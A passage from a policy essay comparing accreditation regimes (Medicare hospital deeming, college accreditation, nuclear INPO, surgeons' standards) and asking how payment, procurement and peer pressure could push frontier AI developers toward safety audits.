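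CMS approved the Joint Commission's programme in November 2009. Margaret VanAmringe, the Joint Commission's vice president for public policy, said that the organisation had expected to succeed but that the process was very complicated. Her account in *Joint Commission's hospital program OK'd for continued deeming authority from CMS* (2010) suggests that power had shifted towards CMS. The Joint Commission now had to seek CMS's approval for any substantial change to its standards or surveys. It had also failed to persuade CMS to accept its approach to approving doctors who treat patients remotely, so it would have to change that approach.

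Federal approval now lasts for a fixed term of up to six years. CMS (2022) approved the Joint Commission for only three, until July 2025, and then renewed it for five, until July 2030. Before the latest renewal, the agency reviewed the Joint Commission's finances, staff and conflict-of-interest policies and watched its surveyors at work in a hospital. CMS explains that it also obtained several changes, including a requirement that surveyors cover all of a hospital's inpatient locations rather than a representative sample.

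CMS's ultimate threat, refusing renewal, would be hard to carry out because thousands of hospitals would need a survey from a smaller accreditor or from state agencies that normally inspect only a minority of them. CMS would probably face the same pressure to keep payments flowing as its predecessors did in 1966. Obtaining changes during each review is therefore a more realistic form of control.

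The Joint Commission's market share seems to have slipped since it lost its special status. *Joint Commission Must Reapply for Hospital Deeming Authority*, published by the nurses' association AORN, put the share at 88 percent of American hospitals in 2008, and the Joint Commission now claims about 80 percent. The two figures may rest on different counts of hospitals, but one would expect a modest loss to competitors after Congress put all accreditors on the same footing. The statutory privilege cannot have been the only thing keeping hospitals with the Joint Commission, since its share is still about 80 percent after almost two decades of competition.

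The government's influence over the content of accreditation is still growing. A rule that CMS issued in June 2026 will require accreditors to use the wording of the Medicare conditions in their own standards. Accreditors will then write only the requirements that are stricter than Medicare's minimum.

### Colleges and student aid

Federal money also became tied to accreditation in American higher education, beginning with veterans' benefits. The GI Bill of 1944 paid for former soldiers to study, and some schools opened mainly to collect their tuition. A 1952 law for Korean War veterans told the federal Commissioner of Education to publish a list of accrediting agencies that he considered reliable judges of educational quality. States could rely on those agencies when deciding which courses veterans' benefits would cover. The Higher Education Act of 1965 extended this reliance on private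 accreditors to federal loans and grants for students in general, months after Congress had done something similar for hospitals.

A college now needs three approvals before its students can receive federal aid. The state must authorise it to operate, an accreditor recognised by the Department of Education must accredit it, and the department must certify that it is financially and administratively sound. The department leaves most judgments about academic quality to the accreditor. Bloomberg Government's *Education Department Rule Aims to Rid College Accreditors of DEI* (2026) states that a college's eligibility for federal funding depends on standards that accreditors enforce.

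Accreditation is harder for a college to refuse than for a hospital because most colleges have no equivalent of the state survey. A college that objects to every recognised accreditor cannot ask for a government inspection instead, so it has to give up federal student aid, which is worth more than $100 billion a year nationwide. A few colleges do without this aid, including Hillsdale College in Michigan, which has still stayed accredited. Federal money made accreditation nearly universal, but colleges that give up the money have other reasons to want accreditation, such as the expectations of students and of colleges that accept transfer credit.

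The government polices this system by recognising accreditors, but this oversight can be slow. The Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools (ACICS) accredited many for-profit colleges, including ITT Technical Institute and campuses of Corinthian Colleges. Corinthian collapsed in 2015 and ITT closed in 2016, both after government investigations. The Department of Education did not withdraw ACICS's recognition until December 2016. Colleges accredited by ACICS then had 18 months to find a new accreditor or lose access to student aid.

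In 2018 a federal judge ruled that the Education Department had failed to consider relevant evidence about ACICS, and Secretary Betsy DeVos restored the accreditor's recognition later that year. The department withdrew it for good in August 2022, after most of ACICS's colleges had left.

The 18-month grace period was reasonable, because students should not lose their loans overnight for their college's choice of accreditor. But it also kept student aid flowing to colleges whose only current assurance of quality came from an accreditor the government no longer trusted. The colleges had little reason to leave their accreditor earlier, because a lenient accreditor gave access to the same student aid as a strict one.

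The government can also use recognition to change what accreditors demand. President Trump's 2025 executive order on accreditation calls for new accreditors, prohibits policies that support diversity and requires attention to "intellectual diversity" (American Council on Education, *Negotiators Pass Draft Rules to Overhaul College Accreditation*, 2026). In February 2026 the Department of Education issued an interpretive rule meant to make it easier for new accreditors to win recognition (Department of Education, 2026). It said it wanted to break up monopolies in the accreditation market, and it lists changing accreditors among the purposes of a $169 million grant competition (Department of Education, 2026).

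A committee of negotiators agreed on broader changes in May 2026, and the Department of Education (2026) published them as a proposed rule on August 20. According to CHEA (2026), the rulemaking's stated aims included lower costs for colleges, more use of data on student outcomes, compliance with civil rights law and more separation between accreditors and related trade associations. Comments were due by September 21.

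Supporters can argue that more choice will weaken accreditors who impose needless costs, and that students would learn more from data on outcomes than from an inspection of procedures. But colleges may use the extra choice to find a less demanding accreditor, as the ACICS case suggests some would. In April, CHEA (2026) objected that earlier drafts would have had accreditors monitor compliance with civil rights laws, which it saw as work traditionally reserved for regulators.

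The law firm McGuireWoods (2026) advised colleges to look for policies that might conflict with the proposed rule, including those on diversity, faculty hiring and governance. The rule would regulate accreditors, but the colleges that depend on them expect to have to change. A government that makes funding conditional on private accreditation can therefore influence matters it has not regulated directly, and a new administration can reverse that influence without changing the statute.

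### Whether hospital patients do better

The best evidence on whether payment-backed accreditation improves an organisation's work comes from hospitals, and it is not encouraging for accreditors.

*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, *BMJ*, 2018) compared 3,337 hospitals that private organisations had accredited with 1,063 that state agencies had inspected instead. It used the Medicare records of about 4.2 million patients aged 65 or over who entered hospital with one of 15 common medical conditions or for one of six kinds of surgery. The study compared deaths and readmissions within 30 days, after adjusting for how ill the patients were, and the ratings that patients gave in a national survey.

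| Outcome | Accredited hospitals | State-surveyed hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of 5 stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Only two of these differences met the strict threshold for statistical significance that Lam and colleagues had set in advance. Accredited hospitals had slightly fewer medical readmissions, and state-surveyed hospitals had slightly happier patients. The gap in medical deaths, about four per thousand patients, narrowly missed the threshold. Lam and colleagues also found no significant difference in deaths or readmissions between hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission and those accredited by its competitors.

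Hospitals choose their route, and those that choose state surveys tend to be small and rural, so differences between the hospitals in the study could hide the effects of accreditation or make it look more effective than it is. The comparison group had also passed an inspection based on the same federal conditions, so the study provides little evidence about what would happen if nobody inspected hospitals. Its results are evidence against the claim that private accreditation protects patients better than state surveys do, which would be the justification for paying extra for it.

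*Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, *JAMA Internal Medicine*, 2017) compared each hospital with itself, which avoided the problem of comparing different hospitals. Because Joint Commission surveyors arrive without warning, patients admitted during a survey week should be much like those admitted a few weeks earlier or later. The study covered 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012, with about 245,000 Medicare admissions during survey weeks and 1.46 million during the three weeks before and the three weeks after.

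Of the patients admitted during survey weeks, 7.03 percent died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 percent of those admitted in the surrounding weeks. After adjustment, the difference was 0.12 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 0.01 to 0.22), or roughly 290 fewer deaths among patients admitted during surveys. To test whether this could be chance, Barnett and colleagues randomly assigned survey dates to the hospitals 1,000 times. The real decrease was larger than 99.5 percent of the resulting changes. The effect was greatest in major teaching hospitals, where mortality fell from 6.41 to 5.93 percent.

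This result suggests that being watched makes hospitals safer, but mortality returned to its usual level once the surveyors had left. If accreditation had made careful practice routine, mortality should have been about the same in survey weeks as in other weeks. Barnett and colleagues could not identify what staff did differently, and they found no significant change in the safety measures they tracked, such as infections with *C. difficile*. Staff may simply have paid more attention, in which case the benefit came from the visit and had little to do with the standards.

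More frequent visits are one possible response. A hospital employee who supported the Joint Commission's latest application for federal approval suggested them as a way to encourage everyday readiness. CMS answered that accreditors may survey more often than every 36 months. But doing so would raise costs for an accreditor's clients, who could move to a competitor that visited less often.

The standards themselves may be another reason for the weak results, since a hospital can fully comply with a rule that lacks supporting evidence and see no benefit to its patients. *The evidence base for US joint commission hospital accreditation standards* (Ibrahim, Reynolds and colleagues, 2022) examined 20 specific requirements that the Joint Commission had introduced in 2018 and 2019, along with the research the Commission cited for them. That research fully supported six requirements, partly supported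 six and did not support eight. This was a small sample of the Commission's rules, and better evidence may exist that it did not cite.

The Joint Commission has long denied that it is too close to the hospitals it accredits. In *Joint Commission's hospital program OK'd for continued deeming authority from CMS*, VanAmringe said that if this were true, the Commission would never change its standards, but it keeps making them more relevant and rigorous. She also argued that accreditors can keep up with medical practice more easily than a government that takes three years to finish a regulation. Both points are a fair answer to the charge of laziness, but they concern only the standards. The outcome studies measured what happened to patients and found that accredited hospitals had at most a small advantage.

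## Payment applied to AI: health care accreditation and government purchasing

Two groups of payers could do for AI what Medicare did for hospitals. Health insurers and public health programmes fund the hospitals that buy AI tools, and they already rely on private accreditors. Governments buy general-purpose AI from its developers or from firms that build on their models. Neither group is yet known to make payment depend on an outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety.

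### Two health care programmes for AI

URAC is a private body that has accredited American pharmacies, health plans and other health care organisations for 35 years. On September 15, 2025, it began selling an AI accreditation, with one track for companies that develop AI for health care and another for organisations that use it (URAC, 2025). Its chief executive, Shawn Griffin, said in Fierce Healthcare's *URAC starts AI accreditation for users and developers of health AI* that URAC had seen no need for such a programme while President Biden's executive order on AI was in force, and that it acted after President Trump rescinded the order.

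Both tracks cover internal controls, regulatory compliance, protection of consumers' information and staff management. A developer must also submit information about its training data, its testing before release, how it responds when a model's accuracy drifts, and what it tells customers about the product's limits. A user submits its plans for testing and monitoring AI tools in its own setting and checking that they suit its patients. An independent board then reviews the application without knowing the applicant's name, so a well-known company should get no advantage.

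Griffin told Fierce Healthcare that URAC looks at "the quality of the program, not the commas or the coding in the tool". URAC warns that its accreditation does not certify legal compliance or the safety and effectiveness of an AI system. A developer can therefore earn accreditation by having a sound testing procedure, regardless of the results.

About ten organisations had signed contracts for the programme by the end of 2025. By September 4, 2026, eight held the accreditation, an uptake that URAC described as one of the fastest in its history. They work in fields such as pharmacy, virtual mental health care and independent medical review. One of them, Guidehealth, qualified as both a developer and a user, according to Healthcare Innovation's *First Organizations Earn URAC’s AI Accreditation*. The list includes no frontier AI developer and, judging by the names, no hospital, although Griffin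 had counted academic medical centres among the early applicants.

The Joint Commission entered the field with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit that clinicians founded and that now has about 3,000 member organisations. The two announced a partnership in June 2025, in which the Joint Commission (2025) promised guidance first and a certification later. The guidance followed in September. Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI's *Guidance on the Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* sets out seven elements:

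1. policies and a governance structure for AI
2. patient privacy and transparency
3. data security and limits on data use
4. continuing quality monitoring
5. voluntary, anonymous reporting of safety events
6. assessment of risk and bias
7. education and training

The Joint Commission (2026) launched the certification on June 1. It regroups this material into five areas and is open to American health systems and hospitals, including small rural ones. Applicants don't need Joint Commission accreditation. In late July, Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey network, announced that it was the first health system to earn the certification.

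Joel Klein, the network's chief digital officer, described the process in TechTarget's *Inside Hackensack Meridian's first-in-nation Joint Commission AI certification*. The Joint Commission chose which staff to interview and which tools to examine from the network's inventory. Its surveyor wanted to see how the network scored each tool's risk. The process took three weeks at the network, which has 18 hospitals and already had AI committees.

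| | URAC accreditation | Joint Commission certification |
|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Developers and users of health care AI | Hospitals and health systems that use AI |
| What it examines | Governance, testing, monitoring and disclosure | Governance, data management, risk and bias, monitoring, training |
| Does it certify AI products? | No | No |
| Known holders | Eight (September 2026) | One health system (July 2026) |
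| Cost of refusing | No known loss of payment | No known loss of payment |

The Joint Commission deliberately left hospitals a great deal of discretion. William Walders, its chief digital officer, told Healthcare Dive that hospitals had asked whether AI in their laundry machines needed a governance review. He answered, "It's up to you," though he would expect a CT scanner to need one. The Joint Commission also considered prescribing who should sit on a hospital's AI committee, but dropped the idea because one person may do several of the jobs in a small hospital. This discretion makes the certificate attainable for a rural clinic, but a payer could not assume that two certified hospitals had reviewed the same kinds of tool.

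### Voluntary for now

Judging by the Joint Commission's own documents, the September 2025 guidance is not yet a condition of hospital accreditation, although some press reports have treated it as one. It is written as advice about what hospitals "should" do, and it says only that a voluntary certification will follow. A Joint Commission newsletter from the same period lists the guidance separately from the changes to the 2026 accreditation standards. Yoo, Ratican and colleagues at the law firm Fenwick also read the guidance as non-binding in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*.

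The mistake is understandable, because the Joint Commission's hospital accreditation opens the way to Medicare payment through deemed status. Klein mentioned that connection when he explained why the Joint Commission's approval mattered to his network. But the network's Medicare income did not depend on the AI certificate. The network applied because it was proud of its process and wanted to see whether that process met the Joint Commission's standards.

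The guidance could still become compulsory, since National Law Review expects it to inform future accreditation requirements. Even then, Medicare payments would give it only limited force, because an AI requirement would go beyond Medicare's own conditions. A hospital that disliked it could switch to another accreditor or to a state inspection and keep its payments. To add such a requirement, the Joint Commission would also have to reverse its recent effort to cut requirements.

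Griffin said that organisations and regulators were each waiting for the other to move first. He reported that more than 20 states had approached URAC to learn about the programme, some with legislation in mind. He also cited the Affordable Care Act, which requires health plans sold on the public insurance exchanges to hold accreditation from a recognised body. The Act shows how a government can end the wait, but it does so through a legal mandate.

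### From the hospital to the model

If Medicare or a large insurer did require hospitals to hold an AI certificate, the requirement would reach a frontier developer only indirectly. The payer would press the hospital, the hospital would press its software supplier, and the supplier would press the company whose model its product uses.

The guidance gives hospitals some of what they would need for the second step. Under the guidance, a hospital buying a tool should ask how the supplier tested it, how it evaluated bias, and whether it will validate the tool on data that resemble the hospital's own patients. CHAI offers a standard "model card" for collecting the answers. The hospital should also consider reserving a right to audit suppliers, with penalties for breaches, although this right concerns their handling of data.

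Hospitals can win concessions this way. Hackensack Meridian's contracts forbid suppliers to use patients' data for their own benefit unless they show how sharing it would improve patients' care. The network had leverage here because the suppliers wanted the data. It has less leverage over how they train their models. Its suppliers include Microsoft, Google and the medical records software company Epic, and even an 18-hospital network is a small customer for companies of that size.

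The demand also changes as it passes along the chain. A payer might want safe care, but the hospital's certificate covers governance, and the supplier can satisfy the hospital with a completed model card. The supplier may then ask the model's developer only for documents. The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI state that their guidance is "not intended to direct the development of AI tools", so a certified hospital has no duty to find out whether the developer is careful. Google's chain is shorter because it develops frontier models and sells directly to hospitals, but the same limit on the guidance applies.

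CHAI once had a more direct plan, a nationwide network of "assurance labs" to oversee health care AI. Fierce Healthcare reports that the plan is no longer being pursued.

The amount of money at stake also matters. Suppose a developer has $20 billion in yearly revenue, 2 percent of it through hospital software. If the hospitals responsible for half of that spending required an accredited developer, and the developer could not replace their business, it would risk losing $200 million. That might be reason enough to seek accreditation, but the company could survive losing 1 percent of its revenue, whereas few general hospitals could survive without Medicare.

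### Federal contracts for AI

A government that buys a model directly from its developer avoids most of this chain. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend that governments require frontier AI audits before they buy AI services for high-stakes work such as health and defence. The contract would specify the risks to examine, the level of assurance and the credentials an auditor must have. They see procurement as a middle ground between an industry-wide mandate, which could impose heavy costs for little safety, and inaction, which would leave auditing to customers and investors, who may not care enough about harm to outsiders. Government demand could also give auditors enough work to build their profession.

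The United States already has a channel for such a requirement. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for federal agencies, added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to its main catalogue of approved products. GSA issued a contract clause for large language models on September 28, 2026, and the clause took effect on October 19. It applies when a language model is a material feature of what the government is buying and the government's data go into the model or come out of it.

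Most of its terms concern data and control. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that contractors may not train models on government data without permission, must report security incidents within 72 hours, and must give the government a means of human oversight. None of the published terms requires an independent audit of the developer's safety practices. Outside assessment enters the arrangement in two narrower ways:

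- Contractors must generally keep government data on agreed premises or in cloud services authorised under FedRAMP.
- They must vet subcontractors that handle the data. According to Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), they can use existing FedRAMP, audit or certification materials as evidence, but a subcontractor's own attestations are also acceptable.

The government relies on its own assessments to check the model's behaviour. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the clause reserves the government's right to run automated assessments for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and other factors of its choosing, and to suspend use of a model at any time. This gives a developer a reason to care about the results. But it is inspection by a customer, and other buyers would learn nothing unless the government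 published its findings.

Under FedRAMP, a developer can also meet a purchasing requirement through another company. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic were still waiting for authorisation, which often takes a long time. FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use* reports that they meanwhile reached federal agencies through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud platforms. This was reasonable for a programme about data security, since the host holds the data. A safety requirement would fail in its purpose if a developer could meet it through its host.

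If GSA did add an audit requirement, suppliers already in the catalogue would find it hard to ignore. GSA changes their contracts in bulk and normally gives them 60 days to accept. While GSA's AI clause was still a draft, National Law Review's *The GSA AI Clause Clock Is About to Start* (2026) warned that a supplier who declined it could lose its whole catalogue contract.

The clause's history suggests that GSA is reluctant to push that hard. The first draft, in March 2026, banned AI components from non-American companies and held contractors responsible for any direct or indirect supplier of the AI, even one they had no contract with. Many contractors could not have made a model's developer comply. After heavy criticism from industry, GSA dropped the ban and, as Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) describes, narrowed the clause. Among subcontractors,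 the duties now apply only to those that handle government data, which is close to what the chipmaker Nvidia had asked for. A contractor that builds on a commercial model is still responsible for the finished service, so it has to negotiate with the developer for information.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The clearest case of the federal government using its purchasing power against a developer's terms did not involve accreditation. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Defense Department would not use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons, and the department refused. Anthropic lost a $200 million contract, and in March 2026 the department designated it a supply chain risk, which barred military contractors from using its technology in their work for the department. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company could not "in good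 conscience accede", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic sues Pentagon over “supply chain risk” designation*, and the company filed two lawsuits.

Those lawsuits produced unusually detailed figures on what public money is worth to a frontier developer. In filings that Business Standard's *Anthropic says Pentagon blacklisting could hit sales, harm reputation* (2026) summarises, Anthropic's executives gave three estimates:

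| What was at risk | Anthropic's estimate |
|---|---|
| Recurring revenue from existing and expected Defense Department contracts | More than $150 million a year |
| Recurring revenue from all public sector customers, expected for 2026 | More than $500 million a year |
| Total 2026 revenue that the government's actions could cost | Up to "multiple billions" |

The last figure is several times the second, so at the upper end most of the loss would have come from private customers. More than 100 of them had contacted Anthropic with doubts, and one financial technology company halved a $10 million contract, citing the dispute. Anthropic had reason to stress the harm because it was asking a court for urgent help. Business Standard's *Anthropic tells judge billions of dollars at stake if US shuns* (2026) reports that the company's lawyer also put the low end at hundreds of millions. Still, the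 filings make it plausible that a government can cost a developer far more than the government itself spends on its products.

An audit clause would probably not have this multiplying effect. The designation marked Anthropic as a danger and drove away companies that did business with the military. A developer that merely declined an audit would lose the contracts that required one, but other customers might hardly notice. The smaller figures in the table therefore better indicate how much pressure an ordinary purchasing condition could exert. Anthropic was prepared to risk even all of its expected public-sector revenue over two restrictions on use.

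The government could turn to OpenAI, which extended its own Pentagon contract to fill the gap, then had to retreat from wording that would have permitted the uses Anthropic objected to. But Microsoft, which has a stake in both companies, told the court that removing Anthropic's software would be costly for government suppliers and that some might find no alternative to it.

The courts have so far disagreed about whether the designation was lawful. In August, a federal judge in California called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September, a divided appeals court in Washington found "ample support" for it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Anthropic has asked that court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes American companies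 to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

The dispute is an awkward precedent for using procurement to make AI safer, because the government used its purchasing power to remove limits that a developer had set on safety grounds. According to Mondaq's *AI For Government* (2026), GSA's March draft would also have overridden suppliers' commercial terms and stopped them from refusing to produce outputs because of their own discretionary policies. As with college accreditation, a later administration could keep an audit requirement while changing what the audit measures.

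### Developers outside the government's reach

Brundage and colleagues concede that even strong procurement policies are unlikely to address all the risks of frontier AI. Some frontier developers don't sell to government agencies. Others put little emphasis on business customers or, like Safe Superintelligence Inc., on releasing products at all, and purchasers can't withhold payment from a company that has no sales. Brundage and colleagues are also unsure how far insurers, investors and business customers would compensate for these limits, particularly in a young industry where profits may be years away. They still regard procurement as a useful start because audits of systems governments use could inform requirements elsewhere.

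Even where the government is a customer, a purchasing condition can be too narrow. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's internal use of its models, since harm can arise before any product is released. GSA's final clause covers the model that the government buys and generally excludes systems that contractors use only for their own internal work. Medicare's assessment of a hospital extends beyond the wards where its own patients stay, and a government could likewise insist on an audit of the whole company before buying any of its products. It would have to be willing to go without the product if the company refused.

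## Professional standing: surgeons, medical schools and nuclear operators

Every company needs people who know how to do its work, even if it doesn't need a particular purchaser's money. If those people agree on what good practice is and avoid employers that ignore it, they can make accreditation hard to refuse before any payer asks for it. American surgeons put this kind of pressure on hospitals nearly fifty years before Medicare, and doctors did much the same to medical schools. After 1979, the companies that ran nuclear reactors tried to put similar pressure on one another.

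### The surgeons' Minimum Standard

Hospitals in the early twentieth century varied widely in safety, staffing and record-keeping. This was a practical problem for the American College of Surgeons, founded in 1913 to distinguish trained surgeons from other doctors who operated. The College asked applicants for fellowship to submit records of their operations, but many worked in hospitals that kept poor records. In 1917 it launched a programme to standardise hospitals. Its one-page Minimum Standard of 1919 required an organised medical staff, accurate medical records, safe facilities, and appropriate services for diagnosis and treatment (Jacobs 2026, *75 Years of Accreditation Reflect a Surgical Legacy*).

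The College's surveyors had started visiting hospitals with 100 or more beds in 1918. Only 89 of the 692 they surveyed, just under 13 percent, met the standard (Jacobs gives about 14 percent). The College announced the total and burned the list of names to keep it from newspapers.

By 1950 the College had approved 3,290 hospitals, about half of those in the country. The improvement was likely larger than the rise from 13 to 50 percent, because the first survey had left out small hospitals, which would probably have done worse. No federal programme paid hospitals for meeting the standard in those years.

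Surgeons could take their patients and the income they brought to another hospital, since private patients usually went where their surgeon operated. Suppose surgeons bring in half of a hospital's paying patients, and a third of those surgeons would leave if it lost approval. The hospital would then lose a sixth of its paying patients, which few hospitals could withstand. Young doctors could also put pressure on a hospital by refusing to work there, since interns did much of the routine work for little pay. The American Medical Association (AMA) ran its own approval programme for internships and residencies, so a hospital that wanted trainees also needed doctors to approve its training.

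Nobody recorded how often surgeons left unapproved hospitals, and some hospitals must have improved because they saw the value of keeping records or wanted to resemble better hospitals nearby. The growth before 1950 is still good evidence that accreditation can spread widely without a large payer behind it. But it took three decades to reach half of hospitals, and it left out many small ones that had few specialists to lose.

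Surgeons could compel hospitals to meet a standard, but their profession also limited what accreditation examined. Ernest Codman, a Boston surgeon whose ideas inspired the programme, wanted hospitals to follow every patient after treatment and learn whether it had worked. His colleagues at Massachusetts General Hospital so disliked the idea that he left to found his own hospital, and other doctors shunned him after he publicly accused surgeons of putting money first. The Minimum Standard required hospitals to keep records, which was far easier to accept than measuring how many patients recovered. The College ran short of money and handed the programme to the new Joint Commission in 1951. The AMA then blocked an early attempt to evaluate clinical care, which it considered a matter for doctors alone.

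### Medical schools and the licensing boards

Around 1900, many American medical schools were small businesses owned by the doctors who taught in them. The schools depended on students' fees, so they had little reason to turn anyone away. In 1904 the AMA set up a Council on Medical Education, which inspected and graded the schools. But professional etiquette discouraged doctors from criticising one another in public, so the Council asked the Carnegie Foundation for the Advancement of Teaching to conduct an independent study.

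The foundation sent Abraham Flexner, a former schoolmaster with no medical training, to all 155 medical schools in the United States and Canada. His report, *Medical Education in the United States and Canada* (1910), described them by name, often scathingly, and recommended closing most of them. The number of American schools fell from about 160 in 1906 to about 80 in the early 1920s.

The decline had begun before Flexner published his report, which gets much of the credit for it. Laboratories and full-time teachers were expensive, and foundations gave their money to the stronger schools. State licensing boards also relied increasingly on the Council's grades and refused to examine graduates of schools with low grades. A student had no reason to pay for a degree that didn't lead to a licence, so a poor grade could close a school without any order from the state.

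In this way doctors' private judgement acquired the force of law. No legislature had created the Council, but the licensing boards included doctors, who were inclined to trust it. In 1942 the AMA and the Association of American Medical Colleges combined their inspections in the Liaison Committee on Medical Education, which still accredits American schools that award the MD degree. Most states now license graduates of American MD programmes only if their programme was accredited. Schools therefore depend on accreditation today at least as much because of licensing law as because of professional opinion.

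Raising a profession's standards can harm people trying to enter it. Five of the seven Black medical schools open in 1910 had closed by the early 1920s, when most other schools admitted few or no Black students. Some of the closed schools were certainly dangerous, but practising doctors gained from having fewer new competitors and would have had an interest in closing schools even if all of them had been good.

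### The nuclear operators' institute

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A commission appointed by President Carter concluded that obeying the regulations was not enough. As GAO recounted in 1991, the commission urged the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". The companies that operated reactors responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later in 1979. INPO was meant to supplement the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. The NRC kept its legal responsibility for safety.

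The operators had good reason to fear one another's accidents. Another meltdown at any plant could have led the government to close reactors everywhere, and since 1975 federal law had required every operator to help pay for the damages from a serious accident at any reactor. Joseph Rees named his study of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) after this predicament. The NRC also says the industry is committed to INPO because it recognizes that any one utility's actions affect all the others.

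INPO sends a team to each plant to compare its operation with performance objectives that the industry helped to write. The team reports its findings to the company's chief executive at an exit meeting, and INPO gives the plant an overall rating, which in the 1980s ran from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Plants with low ratings get further visits to check their progress. Rees describes a regular meeting at which INPO's president showed the chief executives every company's ratings, identified by name. An executive with a weak plant had to sit among the people whose opinion he valued most, who knew that his plant endangered theirs.

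Outsiders do not see the ratings. When someone requested INPO's reports under freedom of information law, the NRC withheld them in full because INPO considered them confidential commercial information (NRC 2019). Confidentiality probably makes plant staff more willing to talk to evaluators. But customers, neighbours and investors can't punish a poor rating they don't see, so the pressure has to come from other operators and anyone else who sees the reports.

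The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* also lists training and accreditation among INPO's main programmes. This is the closest INPO comes to a hospital accreditor, although it accredits a plant's training programmes rather than the whole company. A company that loses accreditation risks more than its peers' disapproval, because INPO's accreditation is accepted by the regulator as a way of meeting the NRC's training rules.

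### Peach Bottom

The best test of INPO's power is the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, which the Philadelphia Electric Company operated. In January 1988, INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the history of the case in a confidential letter to a committee of the company's board. The company's president, John Austin, forwarded the letter to the regulator, so Austin (1988) contains an unusually detailed record of how INPO treated a failing member.

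| Date | INPO | The regulator |
|---|---|---|
| December 1984 | Finds declining performance and tells the chief executive | |
| December 1985 | Rates the plant 5, the lowest grade | |
| June 1986 | | Issues a critical report and summons the chief executive to Washington |
| October–November 1986 | Raises the rating to 4 | The NRC's chairman meets the chief executive privately |
| March 1987 | | Orders the plant to shut down |
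| August–September 1987 | Briefs the board committee, then rates the plant 5 again | Rejects the company's explanation of what went wrong |
| January 1988 | Sends the board committee its full history | |

The 1985 evaluation identified 431 shortfalls, 141 of them in staff performance, according to *Incident Chronology at Peach Bottom Atomic Power Plant* by Three Mile Island Alert, a group that campaigns on nuclear safety. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards at the plant were "unacceptably low". He found the company's managers so defensive at the exit meeting that he sent a special letter about it, and in April 1986 he travelled to Philadelphia to speak to them in private.

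None of this was enough, and the NRC closed the plant on March 31, 1987, after reports that operators had been sleeping on shift. The company's own investigation collected allegations that essentially all the control room operators had slept or been inattentive at some time in the preceding months. Some had played video games, and at least one witness described an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

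INPO kept pressing the company after the shutdown. At the chief executive's request, it assembled five people from the industry to advise on the recovery. In August 1987 Pate told the board committee that the company's plan might well satisfy the regulator, but that the improvements were unlikely to last because corporate management was at fault. The corporate managers blamed the plant's staff. When INPO asked to see the company's internal investigation, they refused, and agreed only after Pate insisted that INPO had "an inherent right to know the relevant facts".

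Austin resigned on February 3, 1988, days after forwarding Pate's letter. In his covering note, he accepted that senior management was responsible, though he thought the letter contained nothing new of substance.

### Peers, the regulator and the insurer

INPO noticed the decline more than two years before the shutdown and rightly gave the plant a low rating in 1985. Pate saw that changes at the plant would not work without changes in the management above it. But INPO raised the plant's rating in the autumn before the shutdown, when at least some of the misconduct was probably under way. Its evaluators judged management well but were evidently less good at finding out what happened on the night shift.

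Private criticism from the regulator was no more effective than Pate's. Its senior official wrote to the chief executive and its chairman met him, but the company changed its leadership only after it had lost the use of both reactors for ten months. The regulator later fined the company, and in September 1988 it confirmed that the fine was the largest ever imposed on a utility (NRC 1988). The regulator was therefore responsible for nearly all of the financial loss. INPO contributed by telling the board, with the authority of other operators, that the managers themselves were to blame. The board might have been slower to believe this from the regulator, which the company regarded as an adversary.

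The NRC and INPO also worked together. In September 1987 a senior NRC official telephoned a member of INPO's panel to complain about the recovery plan, and the panel member passed the message to the company the same day. The Peach Bottom case can't show what INPO would have achieved alone, because the managers it was pressing knew that the NRC could keep their plant closed.

Insurance also gives operators a financial reason to care about their INPO ratings. They buy much of their property insurance from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company they own, which has taken INPO's findings into account in setting its terms. This makes sense because the policyholders would share the cost of an accident at a bad plant. But the saving on premiums is probably small compared with the revenue from a working reactor, and Peach Bottom's managers were evidently willing to forgo it. The threat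 of a shutdown better explains why operators cooperate with INPO.

Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, points out that the industry created INPO only after regulation and insurance had both failed to prevent Three Mile Island. This suggests that peers can add something that regulation and insurance lack. INPO's leaders went further in August 2010, when they told the commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill that self-regulation had transformed nuclear safety (World Nuclear News, *Nuclear the example for safety culture*). They had an obvious interest in saying so, and regulation also changed over the same period. William Reilly, the commission's co-chairman, was interested in a similar body for oil companies, but told Claims Journal (2010) that it would have to supplement strong federal regulation.

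### What professional pressure depends on

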